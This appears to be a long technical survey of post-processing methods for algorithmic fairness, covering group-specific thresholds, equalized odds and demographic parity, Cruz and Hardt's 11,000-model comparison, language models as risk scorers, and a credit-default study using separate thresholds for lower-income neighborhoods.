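Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to be part of training, but their own method still ends with a post-processing step. It splits the data in two, uses the first half to train the most accurate model whose error rates roughly match across groups, and uses the second half to correct the remaining gap in error rates. If that gap is at most α, closing it adds at most α to the share of wrong decisions. The correction helps because the gap left by training can grow with the complexity of the model class, while the correction chooses only four probabilities and so needs far less data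 to get them right.

The first step is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of models. Woodworth and colleagues therefore propose a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which restricts only the covariances between score, group and outcome. For linear models with squared loss, correcting the best unrestricted model after training meets this criterion with no more loss than training a model to meet it. In the two-feature population, that correction removes G and leaves a score that depends on X alone. This works because an unrestricted linear model gives some weight to both features, so the correction can recover X.

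*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) proves that post-processing a score that isn't Bayes-optimal still gives a classifier as accurate as the best fair model in a chosen class, if the score is multicalibrated for that class. This roughly means that the score is calibrated even among the people whom models in the class would single out. The scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are not multicalibrated if the class includes the rule based on X, because everyone in group 1 scores 0.9, but those with X = 1 repay 97% of the time and the others 69%. A lender that has X and the outcomes can correct the scores, but this requires building a second model on top of the first.

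Woodworth and colleagues constructed their population by hand. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) says it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) point to experiments on real data with results more favorable to post-processing.

### Demographic parity as moving scores

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) derives the best correction for demographic parity and a limit on how much worse the result can be when the scores are imperfect. It treats each decision as moving a person from their score to 1 (accept) or 0 (refuse). If the scores are true probabilities, the distance moved is the chance that the decision is a mistake. For someone with a score of 0.7, that chance is 0.3 if they are accepted and 0.7 if they are refused.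 The total distance is then the expected number of errors.

Demographic parity requires every group to end up with the same share of its members at 1. The method therefore looks for the common final distribution that all the groups can reach with the least movement:

minimum error rate = the smallest value, over all shares q, of Σ w_g × T_g(q),

where w_g is group g's share of the population and T_g(q) is the least average distance that puts a share q of the group at 1. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. With only two possible decisions, the cheapest plan always sends the highest scores to 1, so the solution is one threshold per group, with a lottery for ties. The same approach handles decisions with more than two options.

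In the earlier example with 100 loan applicants in each of groups A and B, the lowest expected number of errors with equal acceptance rates is 58, and any shared rate from 50% to 60% achieves it. At 60%, the lender accepts ten people from B with scores of 0.3. At 50%, it refuses those ten and ten people from A with scores of 0.7. Both rates produce the same expected number of errors, so the lender has to use other grounds to decide whether to raise B's acceptance rate or lower A's.

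Demographic parity increases error much more in the two-feature population, where the base rates are 90% and 10%. Even a lender with perfect foresight would misclassify 40% of applicants, because accepting equal shares of both groups means refusing repayers in group 1, accepting defaulters in group 0, or both. The error rate is 42.7% with the Bayes-optimal score and 50% with the classifier that outputs G. Discarding X therefore raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points under demographic parity, compared with 30 under equalized odds.

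A bad score leaves demographic parity intact but makes the decisions worse. Xian and colleagues prove that the extra error rate, compared with the best possible fair classifier, is at most

E[‖f − f*‖₁],

the average L1 distance between the base model's class probabilities f and the true ones f*. With two classes, this is twice the average gap between a person's score and their true probability. Hardt and colleagues' bound compares distributions of scores, whereas this one compares scores person by person. The scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.108 away from the truth on average, so the bound allows 21.6 extra errors per 100 people. The actual number is 7.3.

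### Settling for a smaller gap

An institution may want to narrow a gap in acceptance rates without closing it. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best rule for a lender that trades errors against the gap, with a number λ setting how much the gap matters. The lender should accept a person when

η > c + λ(p − c̄).

Here η is the person's true probability of repaying, c is the threshold the lender would use if it ignored fairness, and p is the probability that the person belongs to the favoured group. The constant c̄ is 1/2 when the groups are equally large.

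If the lender knows the group, p is either 1 or 0, and the rule becomes one threshold per group, c + λ/2 for the favoured group and c − λ/2 for the other. In the loan example, where c is 0.5, setting λ to 0.2 gives thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the acceptance rates are 60% and 50%. Setting λ to 0.4 gives thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, and lotteries among applicants who score exactly at their group's threshold can close the gap completely. Alabdulmohsin (2020) proved in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* that group thresholds, possibly with lotteries at the threshold, are also optimal for a wider family of fairness constraints.

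The formula also works when the lender doesn't know an applicant's group. If there is a 75% chance that an applicant belongs to A and λ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.55. The lender then needs a second model to predict group membership, and needs some records that include the group to train that model.

### What recalibration can restore

Suppose again that a vendor halves every score in the loan example. This does no harm if the lender halves its thresholds too. Xian and colleagues' method can't make that adjustment, because it uses scores and groups but not outcomes, and treats the scores as true probabilities. All the halved scores are below 0.5, so the method rejects every applicant. Rejecting everyone satisfies demographic parity, but it is the wrong decision for 53% of applicants, compared with 29% when the scores are right.

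The lender can fix this if it knows the outcomes for a sample of people from each group. For each group, it calculates the share of people with each score who repay and uses that share as their new score. Here the new scores are the same as the original ones, so the whole loss disappears.

Xian and colleagues show that, once a score is calibrated within each group, their correction gives the best fair classifier that anyone could derive from that score. This is a much weaker guarantee than giving the best fair classifier overall. Recalibration changes the linear model's scores from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.9 and 0.1, but the corrected decisions are still right only half the time.

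Under equal opportunity and equalized odds, a lender with miscalibrated predictions can lose parity as well as accuracy. Xian and Zhao extend the method to these criteria, with a similar bound on lost accuracy. Both criteria depend on who repays, but the extended method uses predicted probabilities in place of recorded outcomes. Xian and Zhao therefore advise calibrating the predictions first when an institution needs a high level of fairness.

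A different criterion, which also starts from calibration, requires repayment rates to be equal across groups among accepted applicants and, separately, among refused applicants. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that simple thresholds can violate this criterion even when the score is perfectly calibrated, and gives a post-processing rule that satisfies it whenever that is possible with the given scores.

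### Miscalibrated and uninformative scores

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) measure miscalibration and lack of information separately, though without fairness constraints. They measure lack of information as grouping loss, the variance in true probability among people with the same score. Recalibration removes miscalibration but leaves grouping loss unchanged. A score of 0.9 for everyone in group 1 is calibrated, but the true probability is 0.97 for some of them and 0.69 for others.

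At a threshold of 0.5, the lumping is harmless because everyone in group 1 is above the threshold anyway. Equalized odds requires a threshold between 0.69 and 0.97, where the lumping makes the decisions much worse. A base model can therefore be good enough for ordinary decisions but not for ones that satisfy equalized odds, and its accuracy before the correction does not reveal the problem.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested nine ways of adjusting trained models, using six language models and 14 hate-speech detection datasets. Isotonic regression, a simple recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve to the scores, improved decisions more than newer, more elaborate recalibration methods did. Recalibration seemed to have reached its limit, and larger gains came from methods that used the original inputs, such as retraining the model's last layer or training a second model on the inputs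 and the first model's output. One version of the second approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

An institution can therefore often repair miscalibration if it has enough known outcomes in every group. If the share of people who repay rises steadily with the score, moving the threshold has the same effect as recalibrating, so thresholds fitted to real outcomes already correct for miscalibration.

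A lender that uses only the score and the group can't repair an uninformative score or tell why it is uninformative. A low ROC curve may mean that the base model ignored a useful feature, or that none of the available features predicts the outcome. To find out which, the lender has to compare people with the same score but different features. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that more informative features raise the groups' ROC curves and widen the range of error rates that the groups can share. In their lending application, using sensitive features under fairness constraints, rather than leaving them out, increased both the lender's profit and creditworthy applicants' chances of getting a loan.

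A score can also be informative about one group and uninformative about another. Suppose the base model uses X in group 1 but gives everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1. The table shows the lowest error rate that post-processing can reach in the two-feature population with this score, with the Bayes-optimal score, and with a score that contains only the base rates.

| Score | No constraint | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
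|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 10% | 20% | 20% | 42.7% |
| Informative in group 1 only | 10% | 50% | 47% | 44.6% |
| Base rates only | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three scores are calibrated within groups and give 90% accuracy before any correction. Equalized odds again brings the better-served group down to the level of the other. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use X to turn away defaulters in group 1, but to match group 1's true positive rate in group 0, it has to accept 400 of that group's 500 people at random, 360 of whom will default. The lender needs a model that uses X in group 0, and better information about group 1 would not help much.

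## Eleven thousand models on census and medical data

Woodworth and colleagues constructed an artificial population in which post-processing fails. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for similar failures in real data. They trained 11,000 models on census and medical records and compared group-specific thresholds with methods that change the training data or the training procedure. In every test, applying group-specific thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried. Hardt is one of the three researchers who proposed the correction in 2016, but the code and the results for each model are public, so others can check the findings.

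### The data and the competing methods

Five of the six datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. In each, the model predicts one fact about a person, such as whether they have a job, from other answers such as age and education. These datasets have between 600,000 and 2.3 million records, and the groups are white, black, Asian and other. The sixth dataset, from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, has only 49,075 records and three groups, and the model predicts whether someone will use medical services at least ten times in a year. Cruz and Hardt also repeated the census tests with only white and black people, which made 11 tests with 1,000 models each.

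They used four ordinary learning methods: logistic regression, neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones, and they usually predict very well on data in tables.

Two of the competing fairness methods alter the data before training. One replaces each record with a new representation that hides the person's group, and the other removes correlations between the group and the other features. Three more act during training. Exponentiated gradient repeatedly adjusts the penalty for each kind of mistake until the groups' error rates nearly match. Grid search tries a fixed set of penalties, and FairGBM builds the fairness constraint into boosted trees.

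Pairing these with compatible ordinary methods gave 20 algorithms. Cruz and Hardt ran each with 50 randomly chosen settings, because settings alone can greatly affect a model's fairness. They trained the census models on 60% of the records, used 20% for validation to choose the best model and fit its thresholds, and kept the last 20% for the final test. For the medical data, the test records came from a later panel of the survey.

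### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Many researchers had reported methods that beat post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors undermine such comparisons. One is comparing methods that start from different base models. If a researcher applies thresholds to a logistic regression and compares the result with boosted trees trained under a fairness constraint, the trees may do better simply because they are more accurate to begin with.

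The other error is to compare methods at different degrees of parity. Most training-time methods leave some gap between groups, whereas post-processing software normally closes it completely. Cruz and Hardt measure the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. In a conference talk on the study, Cruz and Hardt (2024) gave the example of a model with 80.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.44. Reducing the gap to 0.05 lowers accuracy to 79.9%, and closing it completely lowers accuracy to 77.6%. Another method with 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.05 would look better than the fully corrected model, but the original model is more accurate than that method when its thresholds are set to leave the same gap.

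Their remedy is a procedure they call unprocessing, which they use as follows:

1. Take any trained model, including one trained to be fair, and obtain its scores on the validation data.
2. Give each group the threshold that makes decisions about that group most accurate, ignoring parity. This is the unprocessing itself.
3. Do the same for every other model, and pick the one with the highest accuracy.
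4. Return to that model's scores and find the most accurate thresholds that keep the gap within 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on.
5. On the test data, compare each result with rival models that have a similar gap.

Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model. Such models tend to be calibrated within groups, and Cruz and Hardt prove that the cheapest threshold for a calibrated score is the same in every group:

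threshold = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative.

Models trained to be fair change much more under unprocessing. On the income data, it made the models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM about as accurate, and about as unequal, as ordinary boosted trees. Their scores therefore contained much the same information as ordinary scores, and the fairness training had mainly moved each group's decision threshold.

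### Thresholds for approximate parity

To compare methods at the same gap, Cruz and Hardt needed a way to find the best thresholds for any chosen gap. With a tolerance r, each group g can have its own false positive rate FPR_g and true positive rate TPR_g. The best choice minimizes the expected cost

Σ_g [c_FP × P(Y = 0, G = g) × FPR_g + c_FN × P(Y = 1, G = g) × (1 − TPR_g)]

while keeping, for every pair of groups a and b,

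|FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r.

Each group's point must also lie in the area reachable by mixing its thresholds. A finite sample has finitely many useful thresholds, so this area is a polygon and the problem is a linear program, which a computer usually solves in a few seconds.

A small tolerance can remove the need for lotteries. In the earlier example with 100 loan applicants in each group, exact equalized odds required a lottery and produced 55 expected errors. With r = 0.05, the lender can set thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, because the two groups' rates then differ by less than 2.5 percentage points. This produces 54 expected errors, the fewest that the scores allow.

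### What the comparison found

In all 11 tests, applying thresholds to the chosen model's scores matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. The most accurate base model was a boosted-tree model in all five census tasks with four racial groups, though it was not always trained in the ordinary way.

| Prediction | Records | How the most accurate boosted trees were trained |
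|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary training |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Ordinary training |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | After removing correlations with race |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Grid search under a fairness constraint |
| Employment | 2.3 million | After removing correlations with race |

The chosen models' accuracy ranged from 71.3% for commuting time to 83.1% for employment. Before correction, the best income model had a gap of 0.38 across the four groups and 0.16 when the data included only white and black people. In the two-group tests on address changes and employment, the gap was below 0.01 from the start, so these tests provide little evidence of how well any method corrects unfairness.

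Among the competitors, the methods that altered the data lost the most accuracy for the parity they gained, while exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while FairGBM and post-processing each added only a little time. Training under a constraint also gave less control over the remaining gap, which varied widely from model to model.

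On three of the five tasks, the winning base model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that those methods had found more accurate scores, perhaps partly because some of them use far more computing time. A team that trains its own models should therefore include fairness methods in its search, unprocess the results and correct the most accurate one. An institution with a vendor's model can't do this. Setting thresholds may still be the best it can do with the vendor's score, but the experiment doesn't show that this will match what a better model could achieve.

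Cruz and Hardt fitted and tested the census thresholds on people from the same survey year, with at least 100,000 people in each four-group validation set. Parity was therefore likely to hold on the test data. The result does not show whether it would hold in a different population, a question other researchers later tested with the same census data.

### Why the counterexample did not arise

In Woodworth and colleagues' example, the base model discards a feature that would have allowed good decisions under parity. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees trained on large tables avoid this because their scores are probably close to Bayes-optimal. A model trained to estimate probabilities lowers its training loss by distinguishing a 97% chance from a 69% chance, even though both produce a positive decision at a threshold of 0.5.

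Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, found boosted trees almost perfectly calibrated on the same income task, but a calibrated score can still be uninformative. The 11,000 models are better evidence for this explanation. If the most accurate model had lost useful information, another model with the same features would probably have used it and been more accurate when the gap had to be small, but none was. However, many of the other models were also boosted trees, so they may have missed the same information.

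The medical survey, with only 23,380 training records, is weaker evidence. Its confidence intervals were much wider, so a real advantage for another method could have gone unnoticed. Cruz and Hardt also acknowledge that scores from small datasets may be further from Bayes-optimal.

### Several fairness criteria at once

Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) use ROC curves to approximately satisfy several fairness criteria at once. They choose target true and false positive rates for each group from the area its ROC curve allows. Then they find a mixture of thresholds and lotteries that produces those rates while randomly changing as few decisions as possible.

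One of their criteria is predictive parity, which requires positive decisions to be correct equally often in every group. For a group with base rate π, the share of correct positive decisions is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

This ratio would make the problem nonlinear. Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a common value for the ratio, which makes the requirement linear, and solve a linear program. They repeat this for a range of values and keep the best result.

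They tested the method on a neural network that predicts income from the census data, with five racial groups and a tolerance of 0.05 for each criterion. The comparison for equalized odds alone uses Xian and Zhao's method.

| Income data | Accuracy | Gap in positive rate | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in correctness of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
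| Equalized odds | 78% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| All four criteria | 69% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Enforcing equalized odds lowered accuracy by one percentage point but widened the gap in predictive parity, as expected from the impossibility theorems. Meeting all four criteria lowered accuracy by ten points, to 69%. Jiang and Dobriban also computed the best accuracy possible when the target rates are chosen using the test outcomes, and it was also 69%. The loss therefore came from the criteria and the score, and fitting the thresholds on a sample added almost nothing.

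Another combination lowered accuracy even more, from 78% to 57%. It required three rates to differ by no more than 0.10 between groups: the true positive rate, the share of positive decisions that are correct, and the share of negative decisions that are wrong. In the sample that Cruz and colleagues used for the same task, predicting a low income for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time.

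Jiang and Dobriban's results also show larger departures from parity when there is less data. With a tolerance of 0.05, the equalized-odds correction left a gap in true positive rates of 0.06 on the income data and 0.09 on the much smaller COMPAS dataset.

### Deep networks

Cruz and Hardt left out images and text, where deep neural networks are the usual choice. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) argues that fairness penalties during training do not guarantee parity, and that a network trained without regard to fairness may generalize poorly after post-processing.

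Training-time fairness methods can fail because a deep network can often fit its training data perfectly. It then makes no mistakes on that data, so every group has the same error rates and a fairness constraint has nothing to change. The mistakes, and the gaps between groups, appear only when the network is applied to new people. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with tree-based models that also fitted their training data perfectly, comparing a training-time method from Fairlearn with group thresholds fitted on held-out data. The gaps are differences in true positive rate on test data, in percentage points.

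| Model and data | Training-time method: accuracy | Gap | Held-out thresholds: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, income | 81% | 8.8 | 81% | 1.1 |
| Random forest, income | 86% | 7.5 | 86% | 3.3 |
| Boosted trees, heart attacks | 89% | 11.8 | 87% | 2.9 |

With the training-time method, the gap on the training data was zero in all three cases. Delaney and colleagues used default settings, and a team that tuned its models to fit the training data less closely would probably see smaller gaps. Delaney and colleagues also cite a benchmark of medical-imaging networks in which the best training-time methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

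Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived a training-time method and a post-processing method from the same theory and tested both on datasets that included celebrity photographs. They compared each method only with others of the same type, so the main results do not show which approach is better. They also combined the two methods on two tabular datasets, training until the gap fell below a set level and then correcting the outputs. The combination usually performed between the two methods used separately, so a team that has already used one may gain little by adding the other.

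Neither of their methods requires knowing a person's group at the time of the decision. The post-processing method uses a second model to estimate the group, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this model's errors can both reduce accuracy and widen the remaining gap. Thresholds based on recorded group membership don't have this problem.

### Language models as classifiers

To use a language model as a classifier, researchers can describe a person in words, ask a multiple-choice question and read off the probability the model assigns to each answer. Cruz and colleagues did this with 17 language models available in 2024, asking whether people in the census data earned more than $50,000. They gave the language models no training examples, whereas the two conventional models in the table were trained on 1.5 million records.

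In the table, calibration error is the average difference between the scores and the actual frequency of high incomes. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner. Accuracy is measured at a threshold of 0.5. The three language models are versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
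|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.00 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.79 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.84 | 37% |

Gemma ranked people almost as well as GPT-4o mini but gave nearly everyone a high score, so a threshold of 0.5 classified nearly everyone as a high earner. A threshold fitted to real outcomes would correct most of these errors, but it could not close the AUC gap between the language models and boosted trees.

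Some models were also miscalibrated by race. Among people with the same actual chance of a high income, Mixtral 8x22B scored black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people, and Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. A common threshold would therefore hold black people to a higher standard, and separate thresholds could remove the difference. Most of the other models had no gap this large, and some had a gap in the opposite direction, so an institution can't reuse thresholds set for another model.

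Changing the question can also improve calibration. When Cruz and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for a numerical probability, its calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its AUC fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Newer models may be better calibrated, but an institution can find out only by checking their scores against known outcomes.

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, corrected language models whose inner workings users can't see or change. They asked each model to predict the outcome and the person's group, recalibrated the predictions on people whose outcome and group they knew, and used the results to fit a small fair classifier. The method worked with GPT-4o and three models with public weights, on five datasets that included biographies and online comments.

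Its advantage depended on how much data was available. On one income dataset, the language model's answers came to four numbers per person, compared with 97 features in the original table and 4,096 numbers in the internal representation of the smaller Llama model. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four numbers gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness, because a classifier can learn to use them from little data. With more examples, their performance levelled off. Classifiers trained on the original table overtook them, and those trained on the internal representation eventually did best. The loss that Woodworth and colleagues described therefore seems to occur in real data, since the answers leave out information that a fair classifier could have used. Xian and colleagues think it unlikely that a language model's predictions are Bayes-optimal.

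In Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues' *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), penalizing unequal false positive rates during training generally gave a better balance of fairness and performance than correcting a classifier's outputs afterwards. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 to detect toxic comments. Among harmless comments, the model wrongly flagged those mentioning Muslims 89% more often than those mentioning Christians, and those mentioning Jews 48% more often. They compared the two corrections on a classifier trained on PaLM 2's internal representation, where these differences grew to 124% and 71%.

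Atwood and colleagues' result does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's, because it concerns a different kind of correction. Atwood and colleagues assumed that a comment's group would be unknown at the time of classification, so they could not use group-specific thresholds. They instead trained a second model to adjust the first one's predictions. Their result is a warning for institutions that do not record group membership, which may have to rely on this kind of correction.

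The training-time method also could not be used on PaLM 2 when it was accessed only through prompts, because there was no classifier to train. Correcting its outputs reduced the gap without a severe loss of performance. When it was instructed to be fair instead, the model still flagged harmless comments about Muslims and Jews about 40% more often than those about Christians.

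## Default prediction in lower-income areas: better models and separate thresholds

A lender that doesn't record its applicants' race still knows their addresses, so it can set a separate threshold for some neighborhoods. *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) uses American credit records to test whether a lender that adopts a better model and sets separate thresholds could close the gap between neighborhoods and still be better off financially.

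The groups come from the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in areas they had neglected. A census tract (a small statistical area) counts as lower-income if its median income is below 80% of the median for its metropolitan area, or for its state if it lies outside one.

### The credit records and the two models

Meursault and colleagues used the New York Fed's Consumer Credit Panel, a 5% random sample of people with a credit file. They followed the accounts of one in a hundred of these people from 2000 to 2021. They left out anyone already in default, and counted a person as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next two years. Among people who were up to date with their payments, 14.0% in lower-income tracts and 7.8% elsewhere defaulted.

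The study compared logistic regression, which lenders have used for decades, with XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. Both models used about 100 variables, such as balances and past-due amounts. Neither used the person's location, and the files don't record race, sex or income.

It takes two years to learn who defaults, so a lender's model is always somewhat out of date. Meursault and colleagues reproduced this delay by training each model on two years of data, skipping two years, and testing it on the two years after that. They did this eight times, with test periods running from 2004 to 2019. They also set the thresholds on the training years, so this is a harder test than the one in the FICO study, which fitted and measured its thresholds on the same data.

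The simulated lender gains one unit from each repaid loan and loses four from each default, so it breaks even when an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. The ratio varies among real lenders. A typical prime credit card business may need six good accounts to make up for one default, and a subprime business about three.

Meursault and colleagues need outcomes even for people the lender would refuse, so they assume that everyone would handle a new loan as they handled their existing accounts. This assumption ignores the chance that the new loan itself pushes someone into default.

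### What separate thresholds changed

With the most profitable single threshold, XGBoost approved 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income tracts and 91% in other tracts. These two figures come from the last set of training data. But at a given threshold, it approved a slightly larger share of defaulters in lower-income tracts than in other tracts. If residents of lower-income tracts were simply riskier, we would expect both approval rates to be lower there, as they were for group B in the loan example. The combination suggests that the score is less informative in lower-income tracts, and both models did predict default less well there in the tests.

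Meursault and colleagues closed the gap by lowering the threshold for lower-income tracts until the true positive rates matched, leaving the threshold for other tracts unchanged. Hardt and colleagues' method would close it with the most profitable pair of thresholds, which here would make loans slightly harder to get in the other tracts. Meursault and colleagues gave up that extra profit so that no group's true positive rate would fall.

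Across the test years, the full correction removed XGBoost's gap and reduced profit by 0.6%. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced the FICO lender's profit by 7.2%, but that lender had to close much wider gaps between four racial groups. Here the gap was six or seven percentage points, and only about 18% of the people lived in lower-income tracts. The XGBoost result combines all eight test periods, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel out, and parity may not have held in every year.

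The correction also let more defaulters through. The table gives each outcome as a share of all the lower-income residents in the tests.

| Lower-income residents | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Approved and defaulted | 2.3% | 4.1% |

For every 1,000 residents, 96 more people got a loan they could repay and 18 more got one they would default on. The default rate among approved residents rose from 3.8% to 5.7%. Meursault and colleagues count the extra defaulters as harmed by the policy, because a default damages a person's finances and makes it harder to borrow later.

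These counts don't fit the study's other results. They imply that the true positive rate in lower-income tracts rose by at least 9.6 points, more than the gap the correction needed to close. They also imply a profit of 24 units if each of the 96 repaid loans earns one unit and each of the 18 defaults loses four, yet the study reports that the correction lost money. Meursault and colleagues also tried a loss of six units per default, at which the same loans would lose 12 units, so the counts may be for a more cautious lender than the profit figure is. The ratio of about five extra repayers to each extra defaulter is best treated as a rough guide.

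### Whether a better model makes parity cheaper

Meursault and colleagues scaled profits so that XGBoost with a single threshold earned 1,000. Logistic regression with a single threshold earned just under 990, and XGBoost with separate thresholds earned just under 995. A lender that switched from logistic regression with a single threshold to XGBoost with separate thresholds would close a gap of seven points and increase its profit by about 0.5%.

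This shows that the profit gained from a better model can offset the cost of parity, but not that the better model makes parity cheaper. A lender with XGBoost still gives up 0.6% of its profit to close the gap, and it would earn more by adopting the new model and keeping a single threshold. The gain from the new model covers the cost of parity only if a regulator or the lender's own mission ties the two changes together. A lender that already uses XGBoost has no such gain to offset the cost. Testing whether parity became cheaper would require comparing the 0.6% with the cost of the same correction under logistic regression. Meursault and colleagues plot that cost but don't state its value, and they base their argument on the combined result.

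In principle, a better model could reduce or increase the number of errors that parity adds, depending on which group it predicts better. In the loan example, raising group B's true positive rate to group A's 77% adds about 1.4 expected errors. If a new model let the lender find 90% of A's repayers but was no more informative about B, matching the rates would require accepting 22 of the 30 people in B who score 0.3, instead of three or four. The correction would then add 8.8 expected errors. Better information about B would reduce the number of added errors.

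The unfavorable case is realistic. Meursault and colleagues cite Fuster and colleagues, who found that black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers gained less than others from more sophisticated models. A lender that wants parity at a lower cost should therefore check how much a new model improves predictions for the worse-served group rather than rely on its overall accuracy.

### The case for a single threshold

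Even a cheap correction may be wrong in principle. The argument that Corbett-Davies and colleagues made for a single threshold in pretrial detention carries over to lending. They measure the benefit of a decision rule as

E[d(X) × (p − c)].

For a lender, d(X) is 1 if it accepts an applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The applicant's probability of repaying, given everything the lender can observe, is p, and the break-even probability is c. Each accepted applicant adds p − c to the total, so the lender does best by accepting everyone whose p is above c, whatever their group.

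Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability of at least 85% from one group and 75% from another. It refuses an applicant from the first group with an 84% chance of repaying and accepts one from the second with a 76% chance. Lending to the first applicant instead of the second would produce the same number of loans and fewer expected defaults. Meursault and colleagues avoid such refusals by leaving the threshold for better-off tracts unchanged. But if the original threshold was right, the added loans lose money on average, and the people who default on them live in the neighborhoods the policy is supposed to help.

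The fairness argument for a single threshold is at least as strong. If a lender applies one threshold to actual risk, no applicant is refused a loan that someone from another group with the same chance of repaying would get. Even then, true positive rates can differ between groups, as the loan example showed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that institutions have other ways to help. For example, a court could offer released defendants services that make reoffending less likely, without changing the threshold for detention.

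The conclusion depends on what counts as a benefit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects. It gives no extra weight to a repaid loan that lets someone build a credit record and so borrow more cheaply later. The measure also treats the lender's information as fixed, whereas Meursault and colleagues, like Hardt and colleagues, hope that separate thresholds would push lenders to improve that information.

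The theorem also concerns actual risk given everything the lender can observe, not a credit score that ignores location. If residents of lower-income tracts default more often than other people with the same score, holding everyone to the same standard of risk would mean requiring a higher score from those residents. A lender that applies one cut-off to such a score therefore can't use the theorem to show that its rule is the most beneficial.

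### Group-blind methods and their proxies

Some institutions want equal outcomes without openly treating groups differently. Researchers have built methods for them that use group membership to train a model but not to make decisions with it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that these methods still treat groups differently, through features correlated with group membership, and work less well than separate thresholds.

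In their simplest demonstration, Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, so an ordinary model selected women at 26% of the rate for men. The women also tended to have longer hair. A group-blind model trained to equalize the hiring rates did so by favoring long hair, and accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. The model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted several long-haired men whose experience would not have got them hired.

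Separate thresholds avoid this because they preserve the ranking within each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that a group-blind rule with the same acceptance rates can't be more accurate.

Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science. The real admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so the researchers created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An ordinary model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The group-blind method could raise this only to 77.6%. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and close to 100% with a loss of accuracy of less than one point.

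Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public datasets, setting the thresholds to give the same accuracy as the group-blind method. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means demographic parity.

| Prediction | Protected group | Ordinary model | Group-blind method | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
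| High income | Women | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | Married people | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Women | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Leaving a job | Married people | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Leaving a company's service | Married people | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The group-blind method nearly matched separate thresholds only on the marketing data. On the credit card data, it moved further from parity and accuracy dropped from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues tested only one such method, which relies on an approximation, so another might do better. Their proof limits how much better another method could do, but it assumes that the institution knows the true probabilities. Their results concern acceptance rates, so they don't directly apply to equal opportunity.

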